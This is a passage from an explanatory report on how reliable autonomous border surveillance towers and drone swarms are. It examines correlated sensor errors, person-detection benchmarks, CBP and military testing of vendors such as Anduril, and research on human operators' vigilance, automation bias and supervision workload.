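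Research has only begun to deal with these conditions. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarms and found that 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment and 1 per cent included one with more than three drones. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop of 47 experts on non-military drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) criticise current approaches for assuming perfect connectivity and rarely accounting for jamming or spoofing. Results from a few drones may not hold for many, since *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) cites evidence that a flock can abruptly lose coherence when its radio range and turning rate are poorly matched.

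### One person or two?

Before two drones can confirm each other's reports, software has to decide whether they are seeing the same person. Towers have the same problem where their coverage overlaps, but they are fixed, while a drone has to estimate its own position and heading as it moves. If its heading is off by 2 degrees, it will misplace a person 300 metres away by about 10 metres. The software has to allow for this error when it matches sightings, so, as with towers, it may mistake two people for one.

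Appearance is of limited help in matching a target between drones, because a camera at the side sees a man's jacket and backpack, while one overhead sees mostly his hat and shoulders. *CARNet* (2026) reports that changes of viewpoint, rotation and scale, obstructions, and crowds of similar-looking targets make this matching considerably harder than ordinary tracking. It describes one method that represents each target by the triangles it forms with its neighbours. This could help with a group on a trail, but a lone walker has no neighbours, and if a drone misses one member of a group, the triangles change for everyone else.

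In *Beyond Appearance*, Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) combined clues from appearance, surroundings, body shape and the positions of people nearby. They built a test set from up to five moving drones and two ground cameras in parks, squares and sports grounds, with 10 to 28 volunteers in each recording. They report that their method did better than earlier ones. The test was a fair check because it used places and people that had not appeared in training. However, the volunteers had no reason to hide, and the cameras captured far more detail than a thermal camera does at long range.

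A wrong match can hurt someone. If the software *merges* a rancher carrying a rifle with a migrant walking nearby, the migrant may also be labeled "armed", and the swarm may stop looking for the second person. If it *splits* one person into two tracks, it may send a second drone to follow a person who does not exist. Splitting also separates evidence about the same person, so a clear view of a shovel may end up on one track while the mistaken report of a rifle stays on the other.

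### Three reports, or one report three times

Even with perfect matching, agreement between drones may be very weak evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 people in an area is armed, and a drone's software reports "armed" for 90 per cent of armed people and 10 per cent of unarmed people. The report is then nine times as likely for an armed person as for an unarmed one. Among 10,000 people, the software flags 90 of the 100 armed people and 990 of the 9,900 unarmed people, so only about 8 per cent of the 1,080 people flagged have a weapon.

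The same sum is quicker in odds. Before any report, the odds that a person is armed are 1 to 99. Each independent report multiplies the first number by nine:

- one report: 9 to 99, or about 8 per cent
- two reports: 81 to 99, or 45 per cent
- three reports: 729 to 99, or about 88 per cent

Now suppose the man is carrying a shovel over his shoulder, and three drones running the same software photograph him from the same side. If the software on the first drone misclassifies the outline as a weapon, the software on the other two does as well. In the extreme case, the three drones always give the same answer and flag the same 1,080 people as one drone would. The chance that a person with three "armed" reports is armed is then still about 8 per cent, but software that multiplies the reports shows 88 per cent.

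Real drones would fall somewhere between these extremes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, uses a simple rule in which all the members are right or wrong together in some share of cases and err independently in the rest. The same rule suits this example.

| Share of cases in which the drones are right or wrong together | Chance that a person with three "armed" reports is armed |
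|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 8% |

A small amount of shared error causes most of the loss in reliability, and adding drones does not correct it. If 10 per cent of errors were shared and ten drones all reported "armed", a calculation that treated their errors as independent would put the probability that the report was correct above 99.999 per cent, while the true probability would be about 29 per cent.

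The size of this share for drone cameras is an open question. Language models offer only an analogy, but a discouraging one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Drones in one swarm will often run copies of the same model, which makes shared errors more likely still.

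The reports may also come from a single sighting. Suppose drone A reports a man with a rifle to B, C and D, and B and C pass the report on to D. D now holds three reports of one sighting. Engineers call this *data incest*, and *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) says it leads to overconfidence. The error comes from multiplying the reports as if they were independent. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) labels that formula "WRONG!"

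### What designers can do, and what it costs

**Tracking where reports come from.** If every sighting carries a number and the name of the drone that made it, D can discard the copies. This is harder when drones combine reports before passing them on. Suppose A, B and C each take an independent look worth a factor of nine, and B and C each multiply A's report into their own. D then receives two reports worth 81 each and multiplies them to get 6,561, or 98.5 per cent. The correct product is 729, or 88 per cent, because A's look should count once. D can divide out the extra nine only if it knows what A originally reported. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) works through a similar network and shows that exact correction is impossible when the direct link to the first source is missing. With radios that drop four messages in ten, that would happen often.

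The drones could instead pass on every original sighting, but this uses more of a weak link's capacity. Hao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception*, call communication efficiency a critical bottleneck. They also criticise existing methods for sending mainly the parts of an image that seem to contain objects, which reduces misses but leaves false detections unresolved. In their method, drones exchange data about the areas where their detections are uncertain. That could help with the shovel if the software gives its identification a low confidence score, but if all three copies give it a high score, the drones won't exchange data about it. A record of where each sighting came from wouldn't help either, because it would correctly list three separate sightings by three drones.

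A second approach, **conservative fusion**, assumes that reports may overlap, so it does not count agreement between them as new evidence. The best-known version for positions is *covariance intersection*, which *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) lists among methods that need no record of what the drones have already shared. Suppose two drones view a man from directions at right angles, and each measures his position to within 4 metres across its line of sight but only 20 metres along it. If their errors are independent, the best combination has an uncertainty of 3.9 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives each report half its normal weight, which produces an uncertainty of 5.5 metres, less precise than the best combination but still far better than 20 metres.

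The same caution can cause a much larger error when the question is whether the man is armed. The corresponding rule takes a weighted geometric mean of the reports instead of their product. If each of three reports multiplies the odds by nine, the combined result also multiplies them by nine, and the probability stays at 8 per cent. That is correct if the reports repeat one mistake, but if they come from three independent looks, the probability should be 88 per cent. In a search for an injured hiker, such a rule could keep the probability of a real find below the threshold for sending a rescue team.

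**Different angles and sensors.** The remaining option is to make the errors less alike. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (Velez, Hemann and colleagues, 2014) tested this on a simulated ground robot that looked for signs indoors. One planner treated every look as independent and became overconfident after several looks from nearby spots. Another accounted for the correlation between looks and spread them out. With two signs and two decoys, the second planner's precision was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the first, and its path was about 10 metres longer. With one sign and one decoy, the two scored almost the same. The planners also differed in other ways, so accounting for correlation may not explain the whole gap.

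A thermal camera and an ordinary camera are less likely to both misidentify the same shovel, and so are models with different training data. But a second sensor adds weight, a second model needs its own training and testing, and flying to another viewpoint uses battery. A view from the opposite side is stronger evidence because it looks so different, but that difference also makes it harder for the software to determine whether it shows the same man.

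### Compared with a tower

A drone with a poor view can move to get a better one. At a distance of 100 metres, a camera with 512 rows of pixels and a 30-degree field of view covers about 54 metres of height. A standing adult seen from the side then fills about 17 rows, nearly twice as many as in the tower example at 2.8 km. A drone can also look behind a ridge that blocks a tower's view.

A drone cannot stay in position for long. If a small drone flies for 30 minutes and needs an hour to recharge, the operator needs three drones to keep one in the air, before counting travel time. Butler and colleagues warn that drones returning to a shared charging station at the same time could compete for power and set off a chain of mission failures. Computing power is also limited. According to *SwarmNxt* (2026), many commercial drones are closed to outside programmers or lack the computing power to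 perceive, plan and coordinate in real time. Phillips and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, for collision avoidance alone. A tower stays in one place and has room for larger processors and batteries.

The Border Patrol has considered sending a drone to check a tower's alert, which would add a close look to the tower's long watch. The drone would see from a different distance and angle, so the two would be less likely to make the same mistake. They would still share some mistakes if one company trained the drone's and the tower's models on the same archive of border pictures. The drone may also check the wrong person, because someone can walk 360 metres in the five minutes the agency allows for a launch, and the first person the drone finds near the marked spot may be somebody else.

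## Tests of the machines

Researchers have measured how often detectors make such mistakes, mostly by running freely available software on stored drone images. CBP has also tested the towers it buys. The public knows that several makers passed but knows almost nothing about how many people their towers missed.

### Detectors on stored pictures

In a benchmark, people draw a box by hand around every object in a fixed set of pictures, and the software then draws its own boxes. A software box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. *Recall* is the share of marked objects that the software finds. *UAV-CB* (2026) defines *average precision* as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold changes. A perfect detector scores 1.

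HIT-UAV, a common benchmark for finding people in thermal images, contains 2,898 frames that drones took from 60 to 130 metres up, with 12,312 people marked. Detectors do very well on it. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.925 for people, and *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) reports about 0.94. Each person covers 0.09 per cent of the picture on average, but the typical one is 19 pixels tall. With the example camera used earlier for the towers, a person is 11 pixels tall at the range DHS lists for Anduril's standard tower and 3 pixels tall at the extended-range tower's autonomous limit. A longer lens would narrow the gap, but a high score on HIT-UAV is poor evidence that a detector can find people at either range.

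The scores also depend on which pictures the testers hold back from training. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found that the frames of HIT-UAV fall into 39 blocks, apparently one for each recording, and that every block has frames in both the training set and the test set. A detector may therefore be tested on pictures almost identical to ones it trained on, taken seconds apart. When they held out whole blocks, the recall of their own small detector fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent, with the threshold set for one false alarm in ten frames. They inferred the blocks from file names and call the comparison exploratory. YOLO11n, a standard free detector, did much better, finding 54.5 per cent of people in the held-out blocks at 0.14 false alarms per frame. The company that develops the small detector paid for the study, which makes the unfavourable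 comparison more credible.

YOLO11n's recall of 54.5 per cent is consistent with its average precision of 0.94. At the setting that gave this recall, about 94 per cent of its detections were correct. A looser setting would have found more people but raised more false alarms. A buyer who took 0.94 to mean that the software finds 94 people in 100 would be badly mistaken, because at this setting it found about 55.

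Benchmark pictures also contain many people, which makes precision higher than it would be where people are rare. The HIT-UAV test in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* had 2,611 people in 355 pictures. The detector had a precision of 0.898 and a recall of 0.881, so it drew about 260 wrong boxes, or 0.7 per picture. At the same rates, 1,000 pictures of desert with ten people in them would produce about 740 wrong boxes and 9 right ones.

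The true figure may be lower, because some boxes counted as wrong are on the person. An error of two pixels sideways and one pixel up would not matter to an agent, but on a box 4 pixels wide and 12 tall it cuts the overlap to 0.30, which counts as both a miss and a false alarm. When Zhang and Su used a measure based on distance to recheck the boxes that failed the overlap rule, 84 per cent passed.

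Of these papers, *YOLOatr* (2025) tests the task closest to a tower's. It reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising vehicles in thermal images at distances up to 5 km. But a vehicle is much larger and hotter than a person on foot, and *YOLOatr* acknowledges that it did not examine false alarms.

### New ground, new cameras and people who keep still

A detector can perform much worse on images unlike those it was trained on. Two of the three comparisons below use thermal images of drones, not people, so they show how large the drop can be but not how large it would be for a border tower.

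| Change | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings held out of training, people (Venkat and Anjali) | Recall, higher is better | 32.7% | 12.3% |
| Training on other thermal sets, drones (*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026)) | False discovery rate, lower is better | 3% | 76% |
| Training on visible-light pictures, testing on thermal ones, drones (*Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging*) | Average precision, higher is better | 0.995 | 0.429 |

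A threshold set at one location can also produce more false detections at another. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n on colour pictures from mountain search exercises, set its threshold at one location to give one false detection per frame, and kept it fixed. At new locations, the detector produced 1.68 false detections per frame in one run and 3.08 in another. If a tower behaved the same way, a threshold that gave 500 false alerts a day at one site could give about 850 or 1,500 at a similar site nearby. When Zhang and Su placed images of the same people on different backgrounds, the detector's confidence changed. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a change of season.

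Venkat and Anjali's own flights with a colour camera produced the most worrying result for anyone lost in the desert. They counted a person as covered if one of the software's 16 best guesses in a frame fell on the person. At 117 metres, YOLO11n covered a walker in red on bright gravel in 92 per cent of frames, but only when they cut each picture into 24 tiles and ran the detector on every tile. When they shrank the whole picture to fit the detector, coverage was 1.8 per cent. No single setting suited all heights, and at 9 metres coverage with the tiles was only 3.8 per cent.

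The researchers then asked someone in ordinary earth-toned clothes to keep still while lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under the canopy. The person was covered in between 0 and 7.5 per cent of frames. In a bright vest, the same person was covered in up to 100 per cent of frames at 90 metres, but in a third or fewer at 117 metres. The tests took place at one site on two afternoons, and the height, pose and cover all changed together, so the cause is uncertain. A thermal camera might do better. But a person who has collapsed or is hiding more closely resembles the still figure than the walker in red.

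Thermal cameras on drones can find people hidden by foliage if the drones fly low and slowly. Venkat and Anjali describe earlier work by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, whose drone combined thermal images taken along its path to detect them. Flying at a height of 35 metres and a speed of one metre a second, it found 38 of 42 hidden people and gave one false alert. It covered about six hectares in eight flights, so a square kilometre would take more than 130 flights at that rate.

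Detectors have done worse in real searches. Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy took a detector that had found 84 per cent of the people in the mountain pictures and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

### CBP's acceptance and autonomy tests

Anduril's extended-range tower passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024, according to the company's announcement in HSToday. In an acceptance test, the buyer normally checks that a product meets the contract. Neither the announcement nor ExecutiveBiz's report of it includes the pass mark, the number of trials, the terrain or the share of people the tower detected. Anduril had deployed a pilot version to support operations in Texas in November 2023 (Anduril, 2024), so agents were using the design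 a year before it passed.

The second known test concerns autonomy. In April 2026 CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that another round would follow in a month or two. According to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*, he said that third-party validators and Border Patrol agents take part. This is better than vendors testing their own products, but Scott gave no error rates and did not say what a vendor had to do to pass.

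He did not name the four vendors either. CBP has tower contracts with Anduril and with the three companies named in Defense Daily's *CBP Awards New Surveillance Tower Contracts To ATSC, GD, Elbit*, so every current supplier may well have passed. Without the pass mark, there is no way to tell whether all four make good towers or the test was easy.

GDIT announced on 22 April that CBP had certified its towers, possibly as a result of the same test. According to HSToday's *GDIT’s Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, the certificate confirms that the towers qualify for money from the 2025 budget law, which requires algorithms that "accurately detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time". GDIT's announcement gives no minimum accuracy, so a tower that detects 70 per cent of people on foot and one that detects 95 per cent could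 both hold the certificate.

DHS also has a more demanding test, called an operational test. According to GAO, an agent independent of the programme, its users and the developer checks whether a system works in a realistic environment, typically before a decision to go into full production. The tower programme has already passed that point, on the grounds that CBP had deployed every tower approved earlier.

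CBP set three main performance requirements for the towers in November 2021, covering detection, availability and data transmission. GAO reported in June 2026 that the older towers met all three but that testing for future deployments had not begun. It had reported the same status in February 2025. It is unclear whether GAO counts the extended-range tower as old or new. If it is new, CBP ordered more than 200 of them before independent testers had checked them against the requirements. If it is old, the requirements still predate its Texas pilot by two years.

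The job of telling people from animals, which none of the three requirements specifically covers, fell to the Common Operating Picture, separate software meant to combine the towers' data. One of that software's four requirements covered the algorithms for this job. As of February 2025, CBP had not tested that requirement and had paused the work for lack of money. The program manager also told GAO that the algorithms' forecasting and correlation functions were at risk of not working. CBP has since made the software part of the tower program, and officials hope that Anduril's Lattice can fill the gap in the meantime.

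### Military trials

Public evidence from military trials comes mainly from journalists and manufacturers. No military test office appears to have published a measurement of how often a swarm mistakes one person for another.

The best-known failures involve Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported setbacks with several of its weapons. In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice went idle automatically because they were not following their instructions, according to a summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that an August test of Anvil, a system for stopping other drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon.

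A day later, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that Altius attack drones had crashed twice in tests that month. One fell 8,000 feet. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reported that the other went into a spiral, and that a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, had come down out of control during US Army training in Germany in January 2025.

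These incidents are weak evidence about misidentification. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) lists them as AI incidents because the drones fly autonomously, but a mechanical fault can bring down a drone as easily as a software error. The boat failure is more relevant to swarms. Going idle may well have been the safe response, but a dozen boats stopped together, so the extra vehicles in a swarm are little help when one fault affects them all.

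Anduril replied that its problems were typical of weapons development and not signs of an underlying flaw in its technology. A spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents Reuters reported "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments. According to DroneXL (2025), she gave no success rate. Two crashes in several hundred flights would be a respectable record for a drone in development, but the company has not said how many of those tests failed in other ways, and flight hours do not show how often the drones missed their targets.

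Later results look better for the company. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the drones hit every target in live-fire tests at sea. The summary does not give the number of shots. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, five hits out of five would be compatible with a true hit rate as low as 55 per cent, while 50 out of 50 would put it above 94 per cent. A perfect score is also no evidence that the drone would avoid hitting a fishing boat, because civilians are kept off firing ranges.

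### What a pass leaves open

The same arithmetic applies to towers. If CBP sent 30 walkers past a tower that misses one person in ten, the tower would still have about a 4 per cent chance of detecting them all. If a tower made 90 detections in 100 walks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent.

More walks would narrow that range, but they would not make the walkers realistic. Staged intruders are likely to be healthy adults who follow a planned route and have no reason to lie hidden for hours. Few would be children or people too weak to stand. A tower that detects hardly anyone lying down could still have a detection rate of 95 per cent in a test where everyone walks upright.

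The machine also performs better on known terrain. If the maker's engineers can visit the site first, they can choose a spot with a clear view and tune the threshold to the local cattle. Venkat and Anjali's results suggest that a threshold tuned this way may not work at the next site. Operators who know a test is under way also expect an intruder, so they are more likely to open every alert than an agent at the end of an ordinary night shift.

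A short test before purchase cannot show how many people a tower misses in ordinary use. CBP could estimate that number by sending out walkers with satellite trackers at random times, without telling the station, and comparing their routes with the tower's alerts. Ten walks a week would give 520 in a year. If the tower detected 90 per cent of them, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. Some walkers should sit or lie down along the way, and CBP should report the results for them separately.

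### The case for improving towers in service

Makers argue that a test on one day understates what a machine can do if it keeps improving. Anduril kept working on the extended-range tower's autonomy after the acceptance test and, according to Shephard Media, claims that the tower constantly trains its algorithms on site. The company answered the reports of failed trials with a blog post that called such failures, and learning from them, "an essential and unavoidable part" of development.

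Some of the benchmark evidence supports this. If detectors do worse on recordings they have never seen, pictures from a tower's own hillside should help its detector. Better software can also improve detection with the same camera. When Venkat and Anjali passed YOLO11n's top 16 candidate detections in each frame to a larger model on the ground, recall at new locations rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. False detections also fell overall, but the change varied so much between locations that it may have been due to chance.

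Updates also make an old test result less useful, since the tower no longer runs the software that passed. The two runs that gave 1.68 and 3.08 false detections per frame used the same training recipe and the same kind of detector, but different machines and software versions. Zhang and Su trained a detector in two ways and got almost the same average precision, 0.936 and 0.935, but one version's confidence scores were clearly less reliable. A maker that checked only average precision would have missed this difference, though an agent deciding whether to trust an alert might have noticed it.

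As with GDIT's archive, however, pictures gathered in service mostly leave out the people the towers missed. To check whether an update helps, CBP could keep a set of recorded walks that the maker never sees, including some in which people sit or lie down, and test each new version of the software on those recordings before installing it on the towers.

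## Experiments with the people who supervise

Even when a tower has passed its tests, an agent reviews its alerts and is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The agent can see false alarms and wrong labels, but not missed targets, because they trigger no alert. People's ability to catch the errors they can see depends largely on how rare real targets are and how well they do the task without help.

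### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the test he published in 1948, participants watched a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved round it in short, equal steps, and they had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

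*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of experiments that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, participants watched a similar clock while responding to flashes of light. Performance declined much less among those who got a 30-second break every five minutes than among those who got none.

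Psychologists still disagree about the cause. A tired watcher may find it harder to tell a double jump from a normal step, or may want more evidence before reporting one. In a surveillance tower, the equivalents are a poor camera and a threshold set too high. In papers from 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to see the difference. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third explanation, that the watcher has stopped looking. Feedback might correct too much caution, but a daydreaming watcher needs to be interrupted.

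An alert with a sound interrupts the operator, so Mackworth's result is stronger evidence against the old practice of watching screens than against autonomous towers. But if nearly all the alerts are false, an operator who opens them is again searching for rare targets. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger discs were rarer, participants found a smaller share of them but also raised fewer false alarms.

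### Crying wolf

In the earlier example of a tower set to the middle threshold, only 7 per cent of alerts were correct. An agent who dismissed every alert without opening it would be right 93 per cent of the time but would find nobody. Frequent false alarms therefore give people a reason to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

However, people do not always become wary enough of an unreliable aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* gives a rough reliability threshold of 0.75, drawing on a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, among other work. People depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but below this threshold they may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone, though not as well as if the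 person always followed the aid.

This threshold would be a poor pass mark for a border tower. It corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.35, the score of an aid that detects 75 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 25 per cent of everything else. The software in the tower example scores about 3.6, far above the threshold, yet most of its alerts are false because people are rare among the objects it processes.

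### Friend or enemy?

Automation bias is the opposite error, in which a person accepts a wrong label. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants checked an aircraft's features against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

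After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described this adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

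Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and those who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

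Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of that curve is based on few people. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. A separate, direct measure of accuracy showed that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

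A more basic problem is that most participants could hardly do the task. The average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65, and random guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every one wrong.

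A survey experiment like this cannot show how trained operators behave. An agent who has looked at thermal images for years should be harder to mislead than someone who learned the task five minutes ago. But the agent may have spent months with software that is nearly always right about the objects it labels, whereas the survey's advice was wrong about half the time. In earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Real operators could therefore do better or worse than the survey participants. The participants also did not have to keep watch for hours, and nobody would come to harm if they were wrong.

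### The cadets who did better

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the public. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

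In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those appear to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice alone are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

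These figures may understate the effect, because in a task with two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as during practice, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a tenth of the cadets'. By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets much less often than the public.

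Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. They say the AI contradicted the participant in all the trials counted, but the totals, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 45 per cent includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

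The researchers suggest that the cadets' training may explain their results, but they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and had been right in 77 per cent of practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference between the two groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for AI knowledge and practice scores. But the public had taken the survey three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers from one course, not working operators.

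The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. These are the more dangerous kind of error for someone lost near a border tower.

### How many drones one person can supervise

With a swarm, the number of drones per operator matters as well as the quality of each judgement. The *fan-out* is the number of drones that one person can supervise adequately. A common estimate divides the time a drone can be left alone by the time it then needs from its operator, and adds one for the drone the operator is already handling.

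Suppose each drone raises one question every 10 minutes and the operator takes 15 seconds to answer it. The operator can leave that drone alone for the other 585 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is 585 / 15 + 1, or 40. A swarm of 100 drones creates 1,500 seconds of work every 600 seconds, which requires 2.5 full-time operators.

That calculation leaves the reviewer no spare time. Questions arrive unevenly, and some take longer to answer than others, so a queue builds up well before the reviewer is busy all the time. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and take an average of 15 seconds to answer.

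| Drones per reviewer | Share of time busy | Average wait before the reviewer starts on a question |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 40 | 100% | grows without limit |

Three reviewers sharing one queue from 100 drones would keep the average wait to about 21 seconds, and four would cut it to 3 seconds. A real swarm could be harder to handle, because one herd of cattle might trigger review requests from 20 drones at once. If reviewers took a half-hour break after every half hour of work, three seats would need six people at a time, or 18 eight-hour shifts a day. Border stations already short of agents would struggle to fill those shifts.

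Fan-out also changes with the task and with what the swarm is doing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones between clips and improved when it shrank by as much. Changes of two or four drones produced no clear pattern.

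Participants whose swarm had shrunk slightly tended to report a higher workload than those whose swarm had stayed the same size. Losing a couple of drones may therefore not reduce an operator's workload straight away. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, since software can often flag a lost drone and real operators spend more time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems.

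### One commander and a hundred machines

The OFFSET programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested large swarms in mock towns on military training grounds. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed both flying drones and ground robots. On the main days of data collection, each swarm had more than 80 real machines and at least 30 simulated ones.

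Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander's job to that of a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The commander did not steer the robots. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates as overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours. According to Oregon State University, overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time.

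Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. They could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers estimated their visual workload using an average from a model of another task. This estimate did not rise as the display filled up, and the commanders relied heavily on the display, so they may well have been overloaded more often than the results show. On the last day, both commanders worked together to command the largest swarm.

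They also had help from safety spotters who watched the machines, other team members who swapped batteries, and an experimenter who relayed radio messages. Another OFFSET paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes a human team with five roles, including a swarm operator and a swarm health engineer. The team's commander plans the mission but does not directly command the swarm.

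The exercise used printed tags in place of people, which is its most important limitation for assessing harm to civilians. A drone read a tag's number and looked it up in a table that listed it as, for example, a non-combatant or a hostile, so it could not mistake a shovel for a rifle. The exercise is good evidence that a highly trained person with a support team can direct about 100 machines, but it did not test whether that person would notice if the swarm had identified the wrong person as a target.

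### Remedies

One popular remedy is to show operators how certain the software is, but this does not guarantee that they will use it well. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that gave a yes-or-no answer with an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity of 3, enough to be right about 93 per cent of the time if its two kinds of error are equally common. People still used it badly, mainly because they ignored good advice. Their performance with the aid was close to what the least efficient models of combining two opinions predicted, and pairs of human reviewers combined their judgements much better.

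The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about as often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. But the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description carried no information about accuracy. A vendor's unfounded claim of thorough testing might have had the same effect on the cadets.

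Raw images are more promising if people examine them before seeing the label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. In both aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, though neither experiment compared this with showing the advice first. An agent who receives a picture already labelled "person" cannot answer first. CBP could hide the label until the agent has answered, which would add a few seconds per alert. This would help less at long range, where a person may be only three pixels tall and the agent has little to check.

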